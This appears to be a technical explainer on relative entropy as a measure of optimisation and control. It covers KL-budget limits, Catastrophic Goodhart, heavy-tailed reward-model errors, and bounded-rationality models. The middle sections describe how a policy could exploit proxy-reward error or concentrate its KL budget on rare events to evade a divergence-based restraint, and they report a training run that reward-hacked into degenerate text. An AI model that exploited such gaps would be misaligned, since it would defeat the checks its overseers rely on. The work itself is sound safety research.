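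A more promising repair scores policies instead of single outcomes. It credits a policy with the smallest relative entropy of any distribution that has at least the same expected utility. Exponential tilting gives that distribution, as in Todorov's problems. The agent that always gets the middle outcome has a relative entropy of 1.10 nats, but a tilted distribution reaches the same expected utility of 9 with 0.23 nats. The agent therefore gets credit for 0.23 nats, and the other 0.87 were not needed to reach that utility. The gamble gets no credit because the default already has a higher expected utility. A policy's relative entropy is thus an upper limit on its measured optimisation, and the two are equal only if no distribution with lower relative entropy does as well.

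*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts maximum causal entropy, a framework for inferring goals from behaviour, to define a measure of goal-directedness for decision problems and causal models. The measure works with a known utility function or a class of candidate utility functions, which helps with Demski's problem of controllers whose goals are not written down.

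### What a controller can observe

An agent's senses also limit how far it can steer events. Touchette and Lloyd stated this limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) in terms of entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which measures uncertainty about a system's state. Entropy is zero when the state is certain and log N when all N possible states are equally likely. A distribution's relative entropy from the uniform distribution is log N minus its entropy. If the default distribution is uniform, the entropy a controller removes therefore equals the relative entropy of the distribution it produces from the default.

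Let C be the controller's setting, and let I(X;C) be the mutual information between X and C, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state that comes from knowing the setting. A controller that acts blindly has I(X;C) = 0. The theorem is

entropy removed ≤ (most entropy that blind control can remove) + I(X;C)

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller with sensors as a collection of blind controllers, one for each setting c. Given c, the controller acts blindly on the remaining uncertainty, H(X|c), and can reduce it by at most the blind maximum. The final entropy is therefore at least the average of H(X|c) minus that maximum. Since H(X) exceeds the average of H(X|c) by I(X;C), the total reduction is at most the blind maximum plus I(X;C), which proves the theorem.

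Their standard example is a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the bit without observing it removes no entropy. A controller that sees the bit can always set it to 0, so one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the final state is 0 with probability 0.9. The controller then observes and removes 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, the same as for the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time.

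The longer paper takes the blind maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones in which the controller happens to know what matters. The theorem therefore does not imply that each observed bit adds at most one bit of control to what the agent could have managed blind. Suppose a safe has a 20-bit combination and contains a button that turns 1,000 randomly tossed coins to heads. An agent that guesses the combination removes about a thousandth of a bit on average, while an agent that has read it removes 1,000 bits, so 20 bits of observation make a difference of almost 1,000 bits. The theorem still holds, because a blind agent could also remove 1,000 bits if the combination were known from the start.

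Touchette and Lloyd also tested the limit on a chaotic system, a simple equation whose value jumps unpredictably between 0 and 1. Near one of its unstable points, uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so a controller that measures the value to within some interval should never confine it to less than 1.5 times that interval. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controlled range stayed just above this limit. With Gaussian sensor noise, the controller fell noticeably short of the best performance the limit allows. The theorem covers a single step of control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex costs.

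This kind of limit is on capacity. If the controller of the bit can observe only half a bit, it can't remove more than half a bit, however high the stakes, whereas under a penalty per nat of deviation, higher stakes justify more control. But the capacity limit doesn't restrain an agent whose actions need no observation. When the safe is open, anyone can press the button without looking and move the coins 693 nats from their default.

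Entropy also does not reflect some departures from default behaviour that relative entropy does. If an agent moves a system from one definite state to another, the system's entropy stays at zero, but the relative entropy is infinite if the default never reaches the new state. An agent also need not observe its environment at the time it acts. Suppose that in each of 100 states any of eight actions is equally likely to be the best, independently of the other states. A policy that picks the best action in every state must then contain 300 bits of information about its environment, which its designer or its training had to supply.

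### Dust and a decisive vote

Suppose an agent chooses whether each of 1,000 grains of dust lies on the left or the right half of a shelf, when each grain would otherwise have been equally likely to lie on either half. The relative entropy is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the same as for the coins in the safe. Someone who doesn't care about dust ranks all the arrangements equally, so the optimisation power by that person's preferences is zero.

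Measuring relative entropy only over things that matter avoids this result, but choosing those things already expresses preferences. By the data-processing inequality, this restriction never increases the relative entropy. Yudkowsky illustrates the need for preferences with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it, and physics requires the agent to put that bit somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. The two bits are physically equal, so only the agent's preferences distinguish the switch from the photon.

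Conversely, an agent can have a large effect with a small relative entropy. Suppose a committee is evenly split on whether to go to war, and the last member would by default vote either way with equal probability. An agent that makes this member vote for war doubles the probability of war from 1/2 to 1, which gives a relative entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The war itself adds nothing to this figure if it then takes its default course.

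Timing can reduce the action divergence further. In an assembly of 101 members who all vote at random, a single vote decides the result 8 percent of the time. An agent that always votes yes has a total action divergence of 0.693 nats and raises the chance that the motion passes from 50 to 54 percent. An agent that votes last, sees the count, and votes yes if the others are tied but otherwise votes at random has the same effect on the result with a divergence of 0.055 nats.

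Yudkowsky's measure handles the dust example but not the vote example. It assigns one bit to the vote for war, and also one bit to a vote on the colour of a fence if that was equally an even chance. The repair based on the smallest sufficient relative entropy does the same. It ignores the units of utility, so when there are only two outcomes, it takes into account only which one is better. In Todorov's problems, the state cost has to represent how much the outcome matters.

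## What a KL budget limits and when it fails

Although a small relative entropy can go with a large effect, as with the decisive vote, it does restrict how probable an outcome can become. Suppose an agent has a KL budget of b nats for its whole history. Let A be an event, such as a particular accident, with probability p(A) under the default and u(A) under the agent's policy. By the data-processing inequality, recording only whether A happened cannot increase the divergence, so

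u(A) ln( u(A)/p(A) ) + (1 − u(A)) ln( (1 − u(A))/(1 − p(A)) ) ≤ b

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a simpler bound from this one. The parts u(A) ln u(A) and (1 − u(A)) ln(1 − u(A)) add up to at least −ln 2, their value for a fair coin. The part −(1 − u(A)) ln(1 − p(A)) is never negative, so one can drop it. What remains is

u(A) ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p(A))

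For an event with a default probability of one in a million and a budget of 2.3 nats, this gives a ceiling of 0.217 on the event's probability. Solving the full inequality gives the exact ceiling, 0.203. Making the event certain would take ln(1/p(A)), or 13.8 nats, so a sixth of that is enough for a one-in-five chance.

The exact ceilings for other cases are:

| Budget (nats) | Default 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
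|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 2.3 | 64% | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 52% |

The protection a KL budget gives against an event grows only logarithmically with the event's rarity under the default. A one-in-a-billion event is a thousand times rarer than a one-in-a-million event, but under a budget of 2.3 nats its maximum probability is only a third lower. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the default remain very unlikely. That holds only when the budget is a small fraction of ln(1/p(A)), where p(A) is the event's probability under the default. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 1 percent, the budget for the whole history has to stay below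 0.082 nats.

Only the worst policy within the budget reaches these ceilings. To reach 0.203, it has to make every outcome in A about 203,000 times as likely and reduce the probability of every other outcome by about a fifth. An agent has a reason to do this only if its objective rewards A. Under exponential tilting, A would have to add 12.4λ to the reward, where λ is the weight on the KL divergence. If the reward is statistically independent of A under the default, the optimal policy leaves the probability of A at one in a million, however large the budget. A quantilizer that uses the same 2.3 nats to sample from the best tenth of outcomes can't raise any event's probability more than tenfold.

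The inequality also limits how far an agent can suppress something the default usually does, but only weakly. If the default carries out a safety check 90 percent of the time, a policy that never does so diverges from the default by ln 10, again about 2.3 nats.

### Limits on averages

Many harms are matters of degree, so one also wants to know how far a budget lets an average move. The answer comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

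KL(u||p) = maximum over functions f of { E_u[f] − ln E_p[e^f] }

Here E_u and E_p are averages under the agent's policy and under the default. The formula follows from the algebra that made the Bellman equation linear. Let p_f be the default tilted by e^f and rescaled to sum to one. Then

KL(u||p) = KL(u||p_f) + E_u[f] − ln E_p[e^f]

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when u equals p_f. (If no single f attains the maximum, one can still get as close to it as one likes.)

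Now let X be any quantity with default mean m, and choose f = t(X − m) for some positive t. Rearranging gives

E_u[X] − m ≤ ( b + ln E_p[ e^{t(X−m)} ] ) / t

The tails of X determine how useful this is. A quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which is its exact value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most b/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2b)/σ, which leaves

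E_u[X] − m ≤ σ√(2b)

The same argument applies to −X, so the bound also limits how far the mean can fall. With 2.3 nats the mean can move by at most 2.14σ, and doubling that limit requires four times the budget. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies the bound to the reward used in fine-tuning and points out that even a better algorithm can't exceed it.

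The same KL budget can move the mean further when the distribution has thicker tails. Mroueh also gives a bound for sub-gamma quantities, whose tails lie between those of the normal and the exponential distribution. It adds a term cb, where c is a scale parameter, giving σ√(2b) + cb. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a budget of 2.3 nats can raise the mean by 3.9, and 10 nats can raise it by 12.6. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, these budgets can raise the mean by only 2.1 and 4.5.

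A loss that always lies between 0 and L is sub-Gaussian with σ = L/2, so its mean can rise by at most L√(b/2), which is 0.22L at 0.1 nats. If the loss is L with probability one in a million and otherwise zero, the event bound gives a tighter ceiling of 0.012L because it depends on how rare the loss is.

For a known reward one can replace the bound by an exact figure. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy at price λ gains

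λ × ( KL(u||p) + KL(p||u) )

in expected reward. For the optimal policy, ln(u/p) is the reward divided by λ, minus a constant. Its average under u is KL(u||p), its average under p is −KL(p||u), and subtracting one from the other gives the result. In Todorov's coin example, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats at λ = 1, and their sum is the 0.231 by which the chance of heads falls.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as disproving the earlier belief that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. But the two results agree when the reward is normally distributed, because the exact gain is then σ√(2b). The new formula's practical advantage is that one can estimate both the gain and the divergence from samples of the default, before any training.

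They compared these estimates with real policies on two tasks: writing summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 10,000, came close to the theoretical maximum at every divergence. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it. A trained model's measured divergence can therefore greatly overstate the reward gained in training. The part of the divergence that adds no reward may still be harmful, since the event bound applies to all of the divergence.

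### Small allowances add up

A budget also needs a time span. Divergence adds up across steps, so a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 10 nats over 1,000 steps. That is enough to raise an event's probability from a default of 1 in 22,000 to certainty.

An agent can produce a very unusual total without any single step looking unusual. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per toss, it can bias a fair coin to land heads 57 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, the divergence adds up to 10 nats and the agent gets about 571 heads on average, 4.5 standard deviations above the default mean of 500. This is the largest shift in the mean that the bound σ√(2b) allows for b = 10 nats. A fair coin gives at least that many heads about four times in a million.

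The allowance also renews at each step. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-million chance at each step by default, which makes the risk over 1,000 steps 0.1 percent. With an allowance of 0.01 nats per step, the agent can raise the chance at each step to about 1 in 640, and the risk over the whole run to 79 percent.

A total budget prevents this accumulation but lets the agent use the whole budget in a single step. With 10 nats, it can make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, whereas a cap of 0.01 nats on that step would limit the event's probability to 0.3 percent. A designer can impose both limits, but the total has to be small if the concern is what happens over the whole run. A total of 0.082 nats keeps a one-in-a-million event below 1 percent. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, that is 0.000082 nats per step, which would let the agent move a fair coin only to 50.6 percent heads.

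Even a total budget gives little weight to departures from default behaviour that follow rare observations. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by defining their lifetime constraint as the maximum KL divergence over all sequences of observations, so the same budget applies whatever the environment does.

### Heavy tails

Even with this stricter definition, the budget still limits an average over the agent's own random choices, so an agent can depart much further from the default if it does so less often. In the one-in-a-million example, histories that contain the event are 203,000 times as likely as under the default, which counts as 12.2 nats, but the average is 2.3 nats because four-fifths of the agent's histories don't contain it.

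Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this defeats a KL budget when rare outcomes have extremely high proxy rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result concerns heavy-tailed quantities, for which

e^{tx} P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

If the chance that a quantity X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for power laws and the lognormal distribution, then the average of e^{tX} is infinite for every positive t. The Donsker–Varadhan formula therefore places no limit on the mean of X.

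Their first theorem is that no positive KL budget limits the mean when the default distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the default below ε.

To construct one, choose a high threshold t and a number c. Raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were. Every outcome above the threshold is worth more than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

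(c/t) × ln( c / ( t P(X > t) ) )

In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so this product shrinks to zero as the threshold t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence levels off at a positive value.

Consider a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, which has a mean of 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

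| Threshold | Default chance of exceeding it | New chance | New mean | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 0.1 | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.00029 |

If the new chance is slightly larger, the mean also grows as the threshold t rises. Replacing 10/t with t^−0.8, for example, gives a mean of about 150 and a relative entropy of 0.0000005 nats at t = 10^10.

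Researchers in finance had met the same problem when they looked for the worst case among all models within a given divergence of a reference model. According to *What's in a ball?* (2015), relative entropy is inadequate for this purpose even when the reference is only moderately heavy-tailed, such as a lognormal model, because models with an infinite mean can lie within an arbitrarily small divergence of the reference.

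Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, an agent following the construction behaves like the default in nearly every history, but in a few the error is enormous. They prove in their second theorem that the mean of a light-tailed quantity returns to its default value as the divergence goes to zero. The expected proxy reward can then grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than under the default.

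"Catastrophic" here means losing everything that optimisation was meant to gain. But the first theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including heavy-tailed losses. If accident sizes follow a power law under the default, a policy can have an arbitrarily large expected loss while diverging very little from the default.

A third theorem extends the result to language models, where each action adds a word or part of a word and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof adjusts the probabilities of whole texts according to their reward, then derives the next-word probabilities that produce them. The divergence over the complete text stays below ε, so penalising the total divergence instead of the divergence at each step doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness remains even if one measures the divergence over visited states, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

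Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead might help. In the second row of the table, the KL divergence is 0.020 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity's mean can move by at most its default standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared budget limits the mean of any quantity with finite variance under the default. It still doesn't preserve the tail. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that when the default has a power-law tail, divergence limits of this general kind always allow distributions with a heavier tail.

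### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem gives the favourable case. If true utility and the error are light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the price λ goes to zero. Independence is what makes this work. The optimal policy multiplies default probabilities by

exp( (true utility + error)/λ ) = exp( true utility/λ ) × exp( error/λ )

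When the two are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true utility, so true utility is distributed as if the agent had optimised it directly with the same penalty per unit of KL divergence.

The error still uses up part of the budget. If true utility and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, half the nats go towards raising the error. With a budget of 2.3 nats, true utility rises by 1.52, compared with 2.14 for an agent that optimises it directly.

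The tail condition must be stricter than "not heavy". An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed by the definition above, but if the penalty per nat is 1 or less, the agent can increase its penalised objective without limit by raising the error alone. Under a KL budget of any size, an agent with this error and a normal true utility of standard deviation 1 cannot raise true utility by as much as 1. The guarantee holds only if the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, as a normal distribution's is.

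If a proxy's error depends on true utility, light tails don't guarantee that optimising the proxy will keep increasing true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, but the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from the range where errors occur, so strong optimisation keeps true utility below 1.

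When λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, even moderate errors in the proxy reward have a large effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the reward lost by optimising a proxy depends on exp(error/λ). At λ = 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 makes its odds relative to a correctly rated answer about 22,000 times too high.

Two related papers model optimisation as keeping only the options with the best proxy scores. Keeping the best fraction α has a relative entropy of ln(1/α), so we can restate their results in nats. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) assumes that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. If both are normally distributed, the proxy stays informative even under strong selection. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options.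 For thick-tailed errors, the paper suggests that keeping less than the best 14 percent (about 2 nats) may be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.99. Keeping the best 1 percent (4.6 nats) would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal without limit, even if the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero.

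They find, surprisingly, that a lighter error tail makes the goal value fall faster as the required proxy score rises. This result depends on measuring optimisation by the proxy score. In their example, the average goal value among the top fraction α by proxy score approaches α however heavy the error tail is, so each further nat of selection divides that average by e.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

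Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models (language models trained to score text), one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or parts of words). Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the conversational model Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on generated text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a thicker right tail than a normal distribution. Generated text is the more relevant test, since no one would use random tokens as a default policy.

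Sampling reveals little about the far tail, because a sample of 30,000 rarely contains anything with a probability much below 1 in 30,000. A budget of more than 10.3 nats can make such an outcome certain, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its probability under Llama was about e^−1340. Producing it 1 percent of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

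Light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't prove it, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true utility could in principle cancel out. The usual way of training reward models doesn't keep the error small either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns which of two answers people prefer but not by how much, so the error can grow without limit even when the model fits the preferences perfectly.

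These tests date from 2024 and cover two fairly small models. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring the tails of real proxies as future work. The 2026 experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer indirect evidence, since their estimates require the average of exp(reward/λ) under default behaviour to be finite. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly when λ was small. This could be because the rewards are light-tailed, or because the samples missed a few rare, very high scores.

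Kwa and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they deliberately made the error heavy-tailed. In the first, they drew true utility and error from known distributions and kept whichever of n options had the highest sum of the two, for n up to 65,536. With a normal error, true utility kept rising as n grew. In five of six combinations with a lognormal or Student-t error, true utility peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats, and then declined. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is even thicker, true utility never rose noticeably above its starting level.

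In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO and automatically adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. They used a reward model to represent true utility, and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they contained little else, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The failure can therefore arise in ordinary training, although the researchers planted the error here and note that limiting the size of the reward would have prevented it.

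How often it would arise without such help is uncertain. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a fixed penalty per nat, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too. They consider a fixed budget more dangerous. The agent could in principle use most of its nats to improve true utility, but it can raise the proxy far more by making rare errors more extreme.

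Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. A trading agent whose rewards are limited this way has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Averaging several reward models reduces the error in the reward estimate if the models' errors cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models the expected shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but their proof assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't cover heavy tails.

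Optimising against a proxy can lower true reward even in language models whose reward scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent in these cases, for example because the features that earn undeserved reward also make the text worse. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why fine-tuning with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

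## Relative entropy as the cost of deliberation in bounded agents

So far, the relative-entropy cost has represented either the effort of steering a system or a restraint that a designer imposes. Some theories of bounded rationality instead treat it as the effort of making a decision. A person starts with an inclination, such as a habit, and deliberates to reach a considered choice. The further that choice is from the inclination, the more deliberation it is supposed to take. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, describes this effort as a hidden tax on every decision.

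These theories try to explain why agents often fail to pick the best option. Classical decision theory ignores the time and energy needed to find that option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that has to choose which way to flee from a predator and would probably be eaten before it had compared every path.

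### Utility minus effort

Let π₀(a) be the probability that an agent would choose option a without thinking, π(a) the probability after deliberation, and U(a) the option's utility. Ortega and Braun's agent maximises

Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/α) KL(π||π₀)

They call this a free-energy difference, after the quantity that physicists use for the part of a system's energy available for work. The parameter α represents the agent's resources, and 1/α is the price λ of earlier sections. The solution is again an exponential tilting of the default:

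π(a) = π₀(a) exp(αU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(αU(a))

The maximum itself is (1/α) log Z, the net value of having the choice.

Suppose a commuter habitually takes the main road 90 percent of the time, a side road 9 percent and the tram 1 percent, and that these options have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| α | Main road | Side road | Tram | Average utility | Relative entropy (nats) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
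| −1 | 96.3% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| near 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 1.46 | 2.49 | 0.64 |
| very large | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4.61 | 2 |

An agent with α near zero follows its habit, as it would under a high control cost, and an agent with a very large α always finds the best option, as it would under a low one. A negative α makes bad options more likely. Ortega and Braun call this "anti-rational" when it applies to the agent's own actions.

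For events outside the agent's control, π₀ is a belief, and a negative α expresses caution. Ortega and Braun use a negative α to model Ellsberg's paradox, people's tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. In the first urn, half the balls are red. The second urn is equally likely to contain only red balls, half red balls or no red balls, so the chance of winning is one half with either urn. An agent that applies α = −2 to its uncertainty about the second urn's contents values a bet on the first urn at 0.5 and a bet on the second at 0.35. The agent has to apply an α near zero to the draw itself, because applying −2 to everything would lower both values equally.

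Ortega and Braun therefore allow a different α at each step of a sequential problem. A very large α for actions and an α near zero for chance events give the ordinary Bellman equation. Treating every variable as an action with the same α gives Todorov's linear Bellman equation. The agent's behaviour is then random because its deliberation is limited, even if the environment is deterministic. Jonsson and Gómez similarly interpret Todorov's controlled dynamics as a randomised choice among actions with deterministic effects.

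### Where the formula comes from

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability p of what remains, it is higher when p is lower, and narrowing in two stages has the same total cost as narrowing in one. Since probabilities multiply over two stages while costs add, the cost must be a multiple of −log p.

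Ortega and Braun also offer a physical argument. Confining a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature T, takes work of kT ln(1/p), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the space fixes one bit and takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Turning a coin to heads, closing a door or pointing a train north also fixes one bit if both positions were equally likely beforehand. Ortega and Braun apply the same formula to these cases, with a larger conversion factor from bits to energy for each.

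Economists had already derived a similar rule. In *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, Mattsson and Weibull (2002) consider a decision-maker who must make an effort to bring about any desired outcome, and they subtract the disutility of that effort from the utility. In the working-paper version, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, the effort goes into avoiding mistakes. One disutility function, which they characterise by axioms, gives the multinomial logit, a standard model in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(αU). Using relative entropy from a uniform default as the cost gives the same probabilities.

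Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach adjusts the achieved utility for the number of alternatives. With relative entropy as the cost, ten identical options with utility 1 have a net value of 1, because Z in the formula above averages over the default. The usual logit calculation sums over the options instead, so at α = 1 their value rises to 1 + ln 10, about 3.3, merely because there are ten of them.

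Critics of logit models also object that adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go by car or bus, and the bus company paints half its buses a new colour. A plain logit model that treats the two colours as separate options gives the car a probability of only one third. A prior that splits the bus's half between the two colours keeps the car at one half. Ortega and Braun reply that a new set of options may change both the prior and α, though their axioms don't determine how.

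### Counting draws

Rejection sampling is a procedure that turns π₀ into exactly π. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) includes a recursive version of it. The agent draws an option from its prior and accepts it with probability

exp( α(U(a) − Umax) )

where Umax is the utility of the best option. If it rejects the option, it draws again. At α = 1, the commuter always accepts the tram when it comes up, accepts the side road 37 percent of the time and accepts the main road 14 percent of the time. Weighted by the prior, a draw has a 16.5 percent chance of acceptance, so a decision takes 6.1 draws on average.

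In general, a draw succeeds with probability Z exp(−αUmax), so

expected draws = exp(αUmax) / Z = π(best) / π₀(best)

The number of draws equals the largest factor by which deliberation raises the probability of any option. For the commuter, it is 1 with no deliberation, 6.1 at α = 1, 59.8 at α = 3 and 100 for full maximisation. If it followed the relative entropy instead, it would be exp(KL), which is 1, 1.13, 12 and 100 in the same four cases.

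No other way of choosing among draws from the prior can do better. An agent can choose the tram only after drawing it. If the agent makes N draws on average, and bases its decision to stop only on the draws already made, it expects to draw the tram 0.01N times. Choosing the tram 59.8 percent of the time therefore requires at least 59.8 draws on average.

Relative entropy averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the options chosen, so it never exceeds the logarithm of the expected number of draws. It can be far smaller when one very rare option is very good. Suppose an option has a prior probability of one in a million and is worth 12/α more than the others, which all have the same value. Deliberation raises its probability to 14 percent. The relative entropy is 1.53 nats, but the agent needs about 140,000 draws on average. Accepting only the best 22 percent of options gives the same relative entropy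 and takes 4.6 draws on average.

The agent also has to know Umax before it starts. If the commuter wrongly believes that some route has a utility of 3, it accepts each route less often. At α = 3, this mistake multiplies the number of draws by e³, from 60 to about 1,200.

Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper uses best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require this knowledge. In their example, an urn contains balls numbered from 1 to 10, with numbers around 5 the most common, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02. The highest number seen averages 4.9 after one draw and 9.3 after 35. Beyond that, another draw raises the average by less than the penalty, so the agent should stop after about 35 draws.

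Best-of-n sampling is also a form of exponential tilting. If no two options tie and utility is the logarithm of the share of options that score no higher, then α is exactly n − 1. For other utilities the match is looser. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between the tilted distribution and the best of α draws shrinks exponentially as α grows. This is weak evidence of a match for an agent with modest resources, because both distributions converge on the best option as α grows. The theorem holds even if the two start from different priors.

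The sampling interpretation helps with an old objection to theories of this kind. If agents maximised utility minus the cost of thinking, they would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent does, and deciding how to solve that problem would be harder still. Ortega and Braun reply that a bounded agent doesn't reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the formula describes the pattern an observer sees in its choices. This fits Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

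### When the habit is itself well chosen

An agent that meets many situations can reduce its effort by having a better habit. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s, π(a|s) the considered choice in that situation, and π̄(a) the agent's average choice over all situations. The ratio π/π₀ is the product of π/π̄ and π̄/π₀, so taking logarithms and averaging gives

Σ P(s) KL( π(·|s) || π₀ ) = I(S;A) + KL(π̄||π₀)

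The first term on the right, I(S;A), is the mutual information between situation and action. The second is zero when the prior equals the agent's average distribution over actions. This is the best fixed prior, and with it the expected relative entropy equals the mutual information.

Suppose it rains one day in five. Taking an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one has a utility of 1, and a mistake has a utility of 0. At α = 2, each nat of divergence from the person's default subtracts half a unit of utility. Someone whose default is to take the umbrella half the time chooses correctly on 88 percent of days and uses an average of 0.328 nats. With the best default, which is to take the umbrella 10.6 percent of the time, the person still chooses correctly on 88 percent of days but uses an average of only 0.135 nats. Most of the mistakes are then on wet days, when the person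 takes the umbrella just 47 percent of the time.

At α = 1 the best habit is never to take the umbrella and never to check the weather. This is correct on 80 percent of days and requires no deliberation, and the benefit of checking the weather would be smaller than the deliberation cost. The agent starts to take the umbrella on some days only when α exceeds ln 4, or about 1.39. An option with some value can therefore disappear from an agent's behaviour, which doesn't happen with a fixed prior that gives the option a positive probability.

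Economists call this model rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed. Matějka and McKay apply it to a person who can study the options before choosing, but incurs a penalty for the information. The person decides which kinds of questions to ask and how many. They find that the best strategy produces a generalised logit, in which the probability of each option depends on its true payoff and the person's prior beliefs. The umbrella example has this form, with the average choice as the prior.

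Optimising the prior stops it from restraining behaviour. An agent that presses the same button in every situation has zero mutual information between situation and action, whatever the button does. If the prior can vary with the situation, the agent can also vary its actions without diverging from the prior, because the best prior puts all its probability on the best action in each situation.

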